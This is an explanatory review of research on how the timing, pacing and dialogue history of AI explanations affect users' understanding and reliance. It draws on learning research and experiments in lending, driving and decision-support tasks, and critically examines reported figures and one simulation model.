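# How the timing, pacing and dialogue history of explanations affect users' understanding of AI systems

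## What timing, pacing and dialogue history mean, and how understanding is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of this work concerns the content of explanations, such as which facts about a model to extract and how to extract them. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, surveyed 53 publications and wrote that earlier reviews had largely dealt with what to explain and left a gap about how to explain it. How to explain includes the timing of an explanation, its pacing and the history of earlier exchanges.

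In an invented example, a woman asks her bank for a loan, a model scores her application and refuses it, and she wants to know why. The reasons are that her debts come to 45% of her income and she has held her job for only a year. Those reasons stay the same in everything that follows, but the bank can deliver them in different ways. Its website can show her the reasons before or after the refusal. It can put both reasons in one paragraph, or show the debt figure and keep the other reason behind a button. When she returns the next day to ask whether paying off a credit card would help, the chat window may still show her earlier questions or open blank.

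### Timing and pacing

Explanation timing is when an explanation appears relative to the AI's output or action and to the user's own decision. If a bank's model refuses a loan, an explanation given afterwards is late relative to the output, but it may still be early relative to the applicant's decision whether to appeal, reapply or try another bank. A loan officer who reviews the model's verdicts can read its reasons either before she forms her own view or only after she has committed to one. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in May 2022, lists several experiments in which people had to make their own prediction before they saw the model's.

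Pacing is how fast the parts of an explanation arrive, and whether the user or the system sets that speed. The system sets the pace when a chatbot streams its answer, showing the text as it is generated. Adding a "next" button lets the reader decide when to continue. Designers of teaching material use such buttons for segmenting, which means dividing instruction into meaningful parts with a pause between them.

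Progressive disclosure is a related design that gives a short explanation first and further detail in steps or on request. Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, give the example of a recommender with a "Why?" button. Clicking it opens a bar chart, and a further button opens a scatter plot that compares several recommendations. Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, in *Beyond one-shot explanations*, use "one-shot" for the opposite design, an explanation shown once, in full, with no way to ask for more or change it.

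Pace is hard to vary by itself. If the applicant never presses the button, she has read less than someone who got the full paragraph, so comparing the two designs partly means comparing content. Presenting an explanation in steps also puts its parts in a sequence, and people sometimes judge the same items differently when the order changes (an order effect).

### Three senses of dialogue history

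"History" can mean the record, the context or the applicant's memory. The record is the text of the earlier exchanges, which she can reread. The context is whatever part of those exchanges the system uses to compose its next answer. If she types "and if I paid it off?", the system can identify what "it" refers to only if its context still includes the credit card. Her memory is what she remembers from yesterday.

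In practice, the record shown to the user, the context the system processes and the user's memory of the conversation can differ. A window can display a whole conversation although the system now processes only the end of it, and a system can draw on an exchange from last month that the user can no longer see. Designers choose the record and the context separately, using methods that vary a good deal between systems. Nobody chooses what the user remembers, though the form of the explanation affects it.

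*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) provides evidence on that last point. In 27,600 trials, 340 people predicted or tried to change a model's decisions about wines or mushrooms. Some learned from weights, which are numbers to multiply by each attribute, others from a decision tree of if-then rules, and others from both. People found the rules harder to recall than to read, which made their predictions worse, but the weights did not show the same gap. Keeping a record on screen may therefore help more with some kinds of explanation than with others.

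### Kinds of explanation

Most of the experiments use one of a few kinds of explanation. A feature attribution scores how much each input, such as the applicant's debt or her short time in the job, contributed to the output. For images and curves, it is usually a heatmap. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the result, for example that the model would have approved the applicant if her debts had been under 40% of her income. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 papers and found that feature importance was the most common technique, followed by counterfactuals.

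Step-by-step model reasoning is the text a language model writes as it works towards an answer. The text arrives in sequence, so it raises questions of timing and pacing. Neither a feature attribution nor a reasoning text is guaranteed to match the computation that produced the output, so a user can understand an explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

### Measuring understanding

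Objective understanding is understanding measured by a test. The usual test is forward simulation, in which the user sees new cases and predicts the model's output for each. In counterfactual simulation, the user has to change an input so that the output flips. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) proposed a related "what-if" criterion, under which a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output. Logically, anyone who can simulate the model can also make that prediction, but people find counterfactual simulation harder. Participants in the wine and mushroom study did worse when they had to find a change that flipped the output, which Rawshan and colleagues attributed to the need to reason backwards.

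Self-reported understanding is how well users say they understand the system, usually on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. An example with invented numbers shows how much it can differ from test results. Suppose the bank's model refuses people only when their debts exceed 40% of income *and* they have been in their job for less than two years. Our applicant read the first reason, found it clear, and never pressed the button for the second. She rates her understanding at 6 out of 7. She then predicts the model's decisions on 20 new applicants, using the rule she thinks she has learned, that it refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income.

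| New applicants (invented) | Number | Model's verdict | Her prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts above 40%, under two years in job | 4 | Refuse | Refuse | 4 |
| Debts above 40%, two years or more in job | 6 | Approve | Refuse | 0 |
| Debts of 40% or less | 10 | Approve | Approve | 10 |

She gets 14 out of 20, fewer than the 16 that someone who knew nothing about the model would get by answering "approve" every time.

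Her mistake is common. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which non-experts mistook an explanation of one decision for a description of the whole model. It links this to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism better than they do.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap in a controlled experiment with 200 people. Participants saw curves overlaid with heatmaps and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. Each person had 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without. The two classes were equally frequent, so guessing or always giving the same answer would score about 50%. With heatmaps that marked exactly the right stretch of the curve, people averaged 69%, though some stayed near chance. When the heatmap overlapped the right stretch by only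 55%, the average fell to 52.5%.

Participants also rated the explanations, including their perceived understanding. These ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group whose heatmaps were fully correct, which is a problem for anyone who relies on questionnaires when explanations may be faulty. The tests also disagreed in part. Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps could name the pattern the AI used, and some who predicted well described the wrong one. The curves were artificial so that nobody could use prior knowledge. People judging loans have such knowledge, which could help or mislead them.

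Other measures cover what users do with the AI's advice. Error detection tests whether they can pick out the cases the model got wrong. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong, underreliance is ignoring it when it is right, and appropriate reliance is following good advice and rejecting bad. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the loan officer reviews 20 of the model's verdicts, of which 5 are wrong. She accepts 18, including 4 of the wrong ones, and overturns one wrong verdict and one right one. She has overrelied in 4 of the 5 cases the model got wrong. Fifteen of her 20 final decisions are correct, the same number the model would have got right without her. Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can notice errors and intervene. Here it did not improve accuracy, even if she read the explanations carefully.

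Ma distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, and notes that time pressure, workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. An officer with forty files to clear by five o'clock may accept verdicts she does not trust. Higher trust does not prove success, since it does harm when the model is wrong.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory, the small store that holds what people are currently thinking about. Too much load interferes with learning. Experimenters often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed from 16 experiments on tasks ranging from simple mental exercises to aircraft simulation (*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*). *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (HRI Scale Database, 2025) lists its six dimensions as mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand,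 effort, frustration and performance.

In studies of pacing, the separate ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire are more useful than the total score, because a slower explanation could make people feel less hurried but more frustrated without changing the total. The questionnaire is also a self-report, since it records how hard a task felt. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews theoretical and methodological issues in measuring mental workload (HCI is human-computer interaction).

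### How explanation interfaces became interactive

The idea that users should be able to question an explanation goes back at least to rule-based expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules to a specialist's problem and had "explanation facilities". Chromik and Butz take from that period a list of what a good facility should do: explain in natural language, allow follow-up questions, have several ways of explaining, and take account of the user's knowledge and previous interaction. Much of the later work on machine learning offered less. *X-SYS* (2026) describes many of the interfaces from this later work as static displays of heatmaps, examples or summaries.

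In 2018 Weld and Bansal argued for making explanations interactive again, "so users can drill down until they are satisfied with their understanding". But users can be satisfied before they understand enough, as the loan applicant was after one reason.

None of the 91 publications that Chromik and Butz later reviewed combined all four requirements in one interface. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, about half of the 53 publications (49.1%) used a sequential layout, in which users go through the explanation in a fixed order. According to the survey, researchers used this layout because it let them control both order and pace. Users could typically do little more than click "Next", and only two publications used a chatbot. One of the richer designs shows 16 loan applicants in a kind of spreadsheet, where users can sort the features and change values to see whether the model's decision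 changes.

More recent reviews find a larger share of interactive explanations. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, found 44 interactive and 42 static set-ups in 85 articles, though only four of the interactive ones were chatbots. Cappuccio and colleagues counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 non-interactive ones. However, the reviews define "interactive" differently. *X-SYS* calls an explanation interactive when the user's actions can change which model or explanation appears, or which one the user compares or tests. A "Next" button in a preset sequence barely meets that definition. *ReasonX* (2026) still finds that few of the underlying explanation methods are interactive.

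The same reviews show that researchers seldom test understanding directly. Trust is the most common outcome in Cappuccio and colleagues' review, with 33 papers, compared with 14 for task performance. Zhang and colleagues found 126 measurements of explainability, but only two concerned whether users could reproduce the system's reasoning, and the sample question for these asks whether users believe they could give an explanation like the agent's. Their count covers measures of the explanation itself, so it probably excludes some behavioural tests. Dialogue history has received less attention than interactivity. Ma observed in 2022 that most studies used a single round of interaction or repeated the same small task.

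*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023) is the broadest review of whether interactivity helps, covering 48 studies with human users. Interactive explanations raised perceived usefulness and improved the joint performance of person and AI, but they took longer. The studies had contradictory findings on cognitive load and overconfidence.

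## What learning research predicts about pace and mental effort

Cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists have tested on lessons for decades, suggests that the pace of an explanation should matter because working memory is limited. Cavanagh and Kiersch (2022), in *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons*, put its capacity at about four chunks, plus or minus one, where a chunk is a group of details that someone can treat as a single item. Learners also quickly forget whatever they don't actively keep in mind.

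### Why a pause could help

Suppose the bank phones our loan applicant, and a synthetic voice reads out six facts without stopping:

1. Her debts come to 45% of her income.
2. The limit is 40%.
3. She has been in her job for one year.
4. The bank looks for two.
5. The model refuses only people who fail on both counts.
6. Paying off her credit card would take seven points off her debt figure.

That is more than most people can hold in mind at once. New facts displace older ones, and by the sixth she may have forgotten the second. If she doesn't remember the limit, she cannot tell whether seven points are enough.

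If the explanation pauses after the second fact and again after the fourth, the applicant can use the first pause to join two figures into one chunk, "five points over the limit", and the second to form another, "a year short in the job". At the end she has four things to hold in mind, and she can work out that paying off the card would get her the loan.

A pause between facts helps only if the user spends it connecting them. If the user's mind wanders, the facts fade from working memory. Very slow delivery could also do harm, because the user may forget one fact before the related one arrives. Cavanagh and Kiersch list the relationship between working memory's capacity and duration as an open question, so the theory doesn't give an ideal pause length.

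Cognitive load theory also separates intrinsic load, which comes from the material, from extraneous load, which comes from poor presentation. Noetel, Griffith and colleagues (2022), in *Multimedia Design for Learning*, illustrate intrinsic load with national flags and the lymphatic system. A student can learn flags one at a time, but the spleen and the lymph nodes make sense only in relation to each other. A legend that readers have to match to a diagram adds extraneous load. In the loan case, the load from the rule about failing on both counts is intrinsic, because the applicant has to consider two conditions together however the letter is laid out. Putting her debt figure on page one and the limit on page three would add extraneous load.

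Dividing a lesson into parts mainly helps learners manage intrinsic load. The material stays the same, but they deal with less of it at once. An explanation that gives only one reason should therefore gain little from careful pacing.

### The evidence on segmenting

Rey and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of segmenting combined 56 investigations, with 88 comparisons between divided and continuous lessons. They expressed the results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. If test scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, a *d* of 0.32 is a gain of about 5 points. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average learner with the divided lesson scores higher than about 63% of those with the continuous one.

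| Outcome of segmenting | *d* | 95% confidence interval | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better retention | 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.43 | 67 |
| Better transfer | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.48 | 56 |
| Lower cognitive load | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.39 | 20 |
| Longer learning time | 0.92 | 0.20 to 1.64 | 19 |

(Cavanagh and Kiersch print the retention value as .032. That is a slip, since it falls outside the interval they give beside it, and Noetel and colleagues have 0.32.)

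Retention means remembering what the lesson said, and transfer means applying it to a new problem. Transfer is the more relevant result for AI explanations because it is closer to predicting a model's output for new cases. The largest effect, though, is an increase in the time taken. A loan officer with forty files might reasonably decide that a modest gain in understanding is not worth the extra time.

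All four effects also appeared in lessons where the system alone set the pauses. Dividing an explanation into parts can therefore help even without user control, and any benefit of that control needs separate evidence. Noetel and colleagues report an average gain of 0.41 when instructors divided the material and 0.20 when students did it themselves. They suggest that instructors choose more meaningful parts. The two averages come from different comparisons, so other differences between the lessons may explain some of the gap. Still, they give designers grounds to place breaks between the reasons in an explanation, instead of just adding a pause button.

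The best number of breaks is much less clear. Mayer, Howarth and colleagues (2018) found that segmenting a lesson produced a gain of 0.34 on a transfer test, and that extra narration did not change this gain. Sheel, in *Segmenting in Multimedia Learning*, set out to compare presentations in 1, 5, 12 and 25 segments because the best number was still unclear. Cavanagh and Kiersch also say nobody has firmly established the best segment length.

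Rey and colleagues found that segmenting improved retention more for learners who knew more about the subject. This fits the theory badly, since experts already have large chunks to work with and beginners should therefore gain most from good design. Across design principles in general, Noetel and colleagues found no reliable effect of prior knowledge. Designers therefore cannot assume that step-by-step delivery will mostly help people who are new to AI.

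The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The review on segmenting did not formally assess the quality of its studies, and only one of the 29 reviews that Noetel and colleagues examined did. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* pooled 591 effects from studies by Mayer, the psychologist behind much of this work. The average effect was 0.37, and effects declined slightly per year. Segmenting is not among the ten design principles listed in its summary as having large or medium effects.

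### Structure, time or control

Even if segmenting works, it is hard to say why. One possible explanation is that it makes the structure of the material clearer. *The effect of structured stepwise presentations on students' fraction learning*, an eye-tracking study, treats segmenting as "temporal cueing", in which breaks make the natural boundaries in the material stand out. If this is right, a heading might have the same effect as a pause. Research on signalling, the use of arrows, highlights and similar cues, offers some support. Noetel and colleagues report that signals, which add no pauses, raised learning by 0.43 across 209 effects.

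Another explanation is that segmented lessons help by giving learners more time. Learners took much longer with these lessons, and Noetel and colleagues think they used the gaps to consolidate what they had learned. If so, a continuous lesson played more slowly, or played twice, might work just as well. The overall averages cannot separate the two explanations, because the segmented groups both studied longer and scored better. An experiment would have to give both groups the same total time.

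User control is the explanation for segmenting's benefits that appeals most to interface designers. Liu (2024), in *The effects of segmentation on cognitive load, vocabulary learning and retention*, describes segmentation as a way to give learners control over the speed of instruction. Control cannot be the whole cause, since segmenting also helped people who could not control the pace, but it may still reduce mental effort. *The facts about the effects of pedagogical agents on learners’ cognitive load*, a meta-analysis of on-screen teaching characters, found that these characters slightly lowered load in self-paced lessons (effect size 0.18) and had no significant effect in system-paced ones. This evidence is indirect because the studies varied the character and not the pace.

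A "next" button in an AI interface marks boundaries between parts of an explanation, adds time and gives users control of the pace. If an interface with this button works better than a single paragraph, a designer cannot tell from that result alone which of the three to keep.

### Speech that vanishes and text that stays

Speech and animation disappear as they play, so learners must rely on memory to revisit anything they missed, whereas they can reread text. Psychologists call the harm to learning when information disappears before people have finished with it the transient information effect.

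Findings on combining speech and text fit this idea. In the studies that Noetel and colleagues summarise, adding on-screen words to speech improved learning by 0.29, while adding speech to text made almost no difference (−0.04). On-screen words give listeners something to go back to, which readers already have. Cavanagh and Kiersch are more cautious, warning that on-screen text competes with narration for the same verbal capacity, especially when people read ahead of the voice. They recommend showing only key terms and short summaries.

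Speech has an advantage when a lesson includes a picture, because listeners can keep their eyes on it. Reinwein's 2012 review, which Noetel and colleagues include, found a gain of 0.38 from replacing text with speech in such lessons, or 0.20 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. The advantage disappeared when students could set their own pace, and it was stronger for short passages. Listeners have to remember more when a spoken passage is long, and readers with enough time can look back and forth between text and picture.

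These results predict that pacing matters most for spoken AI explanations, such as those from a voice assistant. A spoken explanation should work better if it is short, pauses between reasons and keeps the key figures on a screen. A text message reading "45%, limit 40%" would help the applicant on the phone more than slowing the call to half speed, provided she can look at the message while she listens.

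Readers of a written explanation need less help, because they already control the pace by slowing down, skipping and going back. Noetel and colleagues found that design principles improved learning more in system-paced lessons (effect size 0.41) than in learner-paced ones (0.27). The difference between complex material (0.70) and simple material (0.20) was larger, though it was based on only four pooled effects. Breaking up a written explanation should therefore help mainly when its reasons depend on each other, as the debt and job conditions do.

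Written explanations can still be transient. If each press of "next" replaces the last step with a new one, the reader has to remember the earlier steps, much as a listener would. The problem is milder when a chat window scrolls the first reason out of sight. Streamed text arrives in sequence like speech but then stays on screen, so its speed should matter less to someone who is willing to reread.

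These predictions come from research on lessons, which are normally accurate and which students know they are supposed to learn. An AI explanation may misdescribe the model, in which case good pacing would help users learn something false. Users who have a decision to make also may not want to study the explanation.

### A theory of when to explain and when to stop

Research on segmenting looks for a pace that suits the lesson. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, argue that the right amount of explanation also depends on the user's current state. An explanation that helps a fresh loan officer in the morning could overwhelm her by late afternoon. The researchers think explanations make people question their own judgement, which uses up working memory and weakens their sense of control, and that past a certain point people stop using the AI's help.

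The theory puts this into equations. *A* is autonomy, the user's sense of control over her decisions, and it starts at 1. *I* is the level of information, from 0 (no explanation) to 5 (the maximum). Autonomy changes over time according to

*dA* = μ(*I*) · *A* · *dt* + σ · *A* · *dW*

In words, over each short interval *dt* autonomy grows or shrinks by a percentage μ(*I*), which they call the drift, and also moves up or down at random, as attention does. The constant σ sets the size of the random part. The drift depends on information:

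μ(*I*) = 0.10 − 0.05 *I* − 0.01 *I*²

With no explanation, autonomy tends to grow. It stops growing at an information level of about 1.53, and above that it tends to shrink.

In the model, a user gives up when autonomy falls to a boundary, which equals 0.9 minus 0.1 for each item the user can hold in working memory. The boundary is therefore 0.5 for someone who can hold four items. At an information level of 4, the drift is −0.26, and the equations predict that this person will leave after an average of 2.48 units of time, or about 25 minutes, since Margondai and Mouloua count a unit as ten minutes. Someone who can hold six items lasts about 43 minutes.

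Their main result is a rule that the system should explain at full rate while a little more information does more good than harm, and otherwise stop. They interpret this as explaining when the user feels in control and has taken in little so far, and holding back when the user is worn down. They compared this adaptive rule with constant maximum explanation and no explanation in 1,000 simulated runs. The adaptive rule scored 7.8 for decision quality, against 6.4 for maximum explanation and 4.1 for none. Simulated users gave up in 47% of runs under the adaptive rule, 96% under maximum explanation and 10% with none.

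None of this is yet evidence about people. The simulated users follow the same equations that generate the predictions, so the close match between the two only checks the mathematics. The finding that a moderate amount works best is also partly an assumption, because Margondai and Mouloua chose a quality formula that rises and then falls and set the drift to reproduce such a pattern.

The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, a fixed moderate amount of explanation. Elsewhere, the paper reports a quality of 8.4 for a constant level of 2, higher than the adaptive rule's 7.8. The two figures come from separate calculations, but they are no evidence that adapting to the user works better than a sensible fixed level.

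The paper's numbers also contain errors. The table below compares its values for constant levels of information with the values its formulas give using its stated parameters.

| Information level | Autonomy after 100 minutes, as printed | Autonomy from the formula | Quality, as printed | Quality from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 2.72 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
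| 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 8.4 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 7.2 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 4.8 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 18.4 |

Margondai and Mouloua's printed quality values peak at level 2, which they offer as a prediction for experiments, but their formula peaks at about 3.5. Their cut-off for explaining is also inconsistent. They give it as roughly 3.2 − 1.5 *A*, which falls as autonomy (*A*) rises. If the system stops explaining above that level, it stops sooner for users who feel more in control, which is the reverse of the rule they state in words.

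The most serious gap in this model's treatment of pacing is that pauses do very little. Information builds up while the system explains, and when the system stops, the level stays the same apart from random variation. Users in the model never combine two facts into one chunk, so a break does not reduce their existing load. Margondai and Mouloua list recovery after depletion as a future extension. It remains plausible and testable that the same explanation can help or hurt depending on how tired and mentally loaded the user is. When Margondai and Mouloua published the theory, they were running experiments with people on four of its five predictions, including whether people with more working memory stay engaged for longer.

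## Experiments on when an explanation appears

Learning research is mostly about how fast to explain. Experiments with AI systems have also varied whether an explanation appears every time and when it appears relative to the AI's action and the user's decision. However, researchers often changed the timing of the AI's advice along with the timing of the explanation.

### Before or after the AI acts

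An explanation given in advance can tell people what to look out for, while a later one refers to something they have already seen. *When to Explain?* (Chen, Liao and Sundar, 2024) compared the two in an experiment with 303 people, using a biased and an unbiased AI. Advance explanations seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and later ones when it was not. Showing both explanations tended to raise perceived trust calibration with either AI, despite concerns that the content was redundant.

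Chen and colleagues describe these outcomes as users' perceptions. Perceived trust calibration is the user's own sense of trusting the AI about as much as it deserves. A loan officer could feel sure of that and still approve the model's worst recommendations. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding as more accurate trust calibration, which perceptions alone cannot establish. The advice is also hard to apply, since a designer who already knew that a model was biased would do better to fix it than to change when its explanations appear.

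Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018) had made the same comparison for automated driving some years earlier. In *Explanations and Expectations*, they put people in a driving simulator in which an automated car did something unexpected three times per drive. In one drive the car gave no explanation. In the others, it gave the reason seven seconds before the action, within a second after it, or seven seconds before it along with a request for permission. They had only eight participants when they published. Trust averaged 5.9 with the advance explanation alone and 5.6 in each of the other drives. No result was significant, and they drew no conclusions.

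Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, reported results for the same four conditions from 32 people, who may include the original eight. A typical advance message was "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." Trust was significantly higher with advance explanations than in each of the other three drives. However, the average for the two drives with an explanation before or after the action was not significantly higher than for the drive without one. Asking for permission did not raise trust either, and participants rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that announced its plans.

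Mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives, but this is weak evidence that timing has no effect on workload. Passengers rated their workload at 3.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 20. They never had to take the wheel, so an explanation could save them little effort. Later papers have still overstated the study's findings. For example, Bairy and colleagues list both Michigan studies among those showing that timing affects trust and mental workload.

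The trust result is harder to interpret because each drive had different events. With advance explanations, passengers met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. With late ones, they met a police car on the shoulder, a road hazard and a truck that had stopped abruptly. Du and colleagues balanced the types of event across the drives, but the abruptly stopped truck was probably more alarming than the slow oversized vehicle, which could explain some of the difference in trust.

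Earlier driving studies are consistent with this but don't settle the question, because each used only one timing. Three studies reviewed by Du and colleagues gave explanations before the car acted and found benefits such as higher trust or acceptance. A fourth, by Körber and colleagues, gave explanations after the car had asked the driver to take over. Participants reported understanding the system and the reasons for the takeovers better, but their self-reported trust did not rise significantly.

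More recent driving research has examined how early an advance explanation should come. Bairy and colleagues had 17 people play a game in which a colour word told them which coins to collect. Players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the word, close to the three seconds that an earlier model of attention had predicted. Three seconds is at best a minimum for designers, because some players took longer than average and a word like "red" gives an instruction without a reason. A sentence about a blocked road takes longer to understand, so the seven seconds used in the Michigan simulator seem sensible.

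*When2Talk* (2026) tests whether an in-car agent should speak at once, wait or stay silent. After each event, riders rate whether the car's communication was useful for understanding what happened. This rating is more relevant to understanding than a trust scale, but it records riders' own judgments and doesn't test what they understood.

### Before or after the user decides

People who see a suggestion before they have thought about a case tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If a loan officer opens a file and first reads "refuse, debts 45% of income", she may look through the rest for confirmation. When she has to record her own verdict first, she reads the file without the anchor, and any disagreement with the model becomes obvious. But she may also grow attached to her verdict and ignore the model when it is right.

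*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this idea with cognitive forcing, designs that push people to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suspected that people rarely think through each explanation and instead develop a general habit of following the AI or not. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them by giving the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the meals, the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

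Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 199 people, each of whom used two designs. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was. Three "cognitive forcing" designs delayed both. One showed a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. Another made people give their own answer first, which they could change after seeing the AI's suggestion. The third showed the AI's suggestion only if people clicked a button. For the main comparison, the researchers pooled the three forcing designs.

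| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On the difficult meals, where the AI's advice was wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time, while people who saw the AI's answer at once almost never did. Cognitive forcing recovered just under half of that loss, but it made no difference to accuracy over all meals. The averages imply that people got about 72% of the other meals right when the AI's answer appeared at once and 67% with cognitive forcing, so neglecting good advice roughly cancelled the gain from resisting bad advice.

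The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether committing to an answer matters or whether half a minute to look at the photo would work just as well. We also cannot isolate the effect of the explanation, because it always appeared together with the suggestion. Overreliance fell significantly only for the choice of which ingredient to remove. For the complete answer, which included the replacement, it fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

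A more recent experiment found the opposite effect. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to imagine working in a student support office and to predict which of 15 students would drop out. The AI was right about 11 of them. Half of the participants saw its prediction immediately (a "one-step workflow"). The other half made a first choice, saw the prediction and then made a final choice (a "two-step workflow"). About half of each group also got an explanation that highlighted the three most relevant facts about the student.

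People who decided first (the two-step group) accepted more wrong predictions than the one-step group, with or without explanations. Their reported odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high. If half of the one-step group had accepted a wrong prediction, about 61% of the two-step group would have done so. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was 73%, the same as the AI would have scored alone.

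Differences between the two tasks could explain the conflict. The AI's mistakes about meals were visible in the photo, so anyone who had looked for themselves could notice the missing potatoes or rice. A table of grades doesn't show whether a student will drop out, and a person with only a weak hunch has little reason to stick to it when the AI disagrees. Deciding first should help most when users can spot the AI's error on their own. The student result also rests on just four wrong predictions, the same four for everyone, and different cases might have produced a different result. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier evidence more favourable to deciding first, a study in which veterinary radiologists who did so agreed with the AI less often.

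### How long people look, and when they change their minds

An explanation can only help someone who reads it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, examined this with data from 283 people who did the student task in two steps. Some saw no explanation, and others saw the same kind of information as highlighting, a bar chart or a text. (The groups with no explanation and with highlighting are the same size as the two-step groups in the 2026 paper and are probably the same people, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.)

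Participants spent a median of 5.9 seconds on the final decision, including any time spent reading. In 45% of cases they took less than five seconds. In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the answer that both the data and the AI contradicted. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction. Some may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong, but it is hard to believe that most did.

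People who decided within two seconds of seeing the AI's suggestion were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, presumably because the slow cases were harder, so skimming was not simply laziness. People also took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. On the case with the hidden instruction, the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. People have little reason to study an explanation when the AI has just confirmed their answer. They are therefore likely to read explanations shown after a decision mainly when they disagree with the AI, and to skip them when both have made the same mistake.

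When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. They switched in 48% of the cases where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much. Text explanations were the most persuasive. Spillner and colleagues write that text made people 6.5 times as likely to switch as no explanation did, but 6.5 is an odds ratio, so this wording exaggerates the effect. If 36% of people switched without an explanation, for example, an odds ratio of 6.5 would mean that 79% switched with text, a little over double. The figure also applies only to people without experience of AI, and the effect was much smaller for the others.

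The most worrying result in the paper is that, with text, those inexperienced users switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73% of cases) as when it was right (77%). The explanation made them follow the AI without helping them judge whether it was right. Participants with experience of AI did somewhat better with text, switching in 51% of cases when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

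All of these results come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers began after their original plan failed. The first round used highlighting with predetermined answers, while the second used text and bar charts with a real, deliberately weakened model. This weakens the comparison between formats, because differences in how the explanations were produced could account for some of the differences in switching.

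The analysis also raises a doubt about Spillner and colleagues' later explanation of their 2026 result. They suggested that people who had already spent time on a first choice were more open to the AI afterwards, but in the 2025 data, people who spent longer on the first choice were less likely to switch. Both could be true, since the 2026 explanation compares different workflows and the 2025 finding compares people within one workflow. If so, time spent thinking is a poor explanation for the extra overreliance.

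Another design shows the AI's view only when it differs from the user's. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, where 86 people judged whether two photos showed the same person. The AI was right in 92.5% of cases. People who decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs were correct 93.2% of the time. That was better than working without advice but not significantly different from seeing the advice from the start.

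The design does not help when the user and the AI make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement and the user gets no second chance. People accepted wrong advice that they saw in 0.9% of all trials, down from 2.1% when the advice appeared immediately. But in another 1.9% of trials, they had independently given the AI's wrong answer. In total, they agreed with a mistaken AI in 2.8% of trials, more often than the 2.1% when the advice appeared immediately.

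### Always or only when needed

If people skip most explanations, a designer might show explanations only when they are needed, but this requires a way to decide when that is. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) based that decision mainly on the AI's estimate of its own confidence. They were designing for smartwatches, where a long explanation fills the screen. In their laboratory, 44 people watched 30-second videos of everyday activities filmed from the wearer's point of view. They imagined being the wearer and accepted or dismissed an action that the AI suggested on a simulated watch.

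Every participant tried four versions. One showed no explanations, and another always showed a written explanation. A third always showed a structured explanation listing the user's supposed goal, activity, location and the object in use. The fourth, adaptive version used the structured format but showed the explanation automatically only when the AI's confidence was low. Otherwise, users had to press a button to see it.

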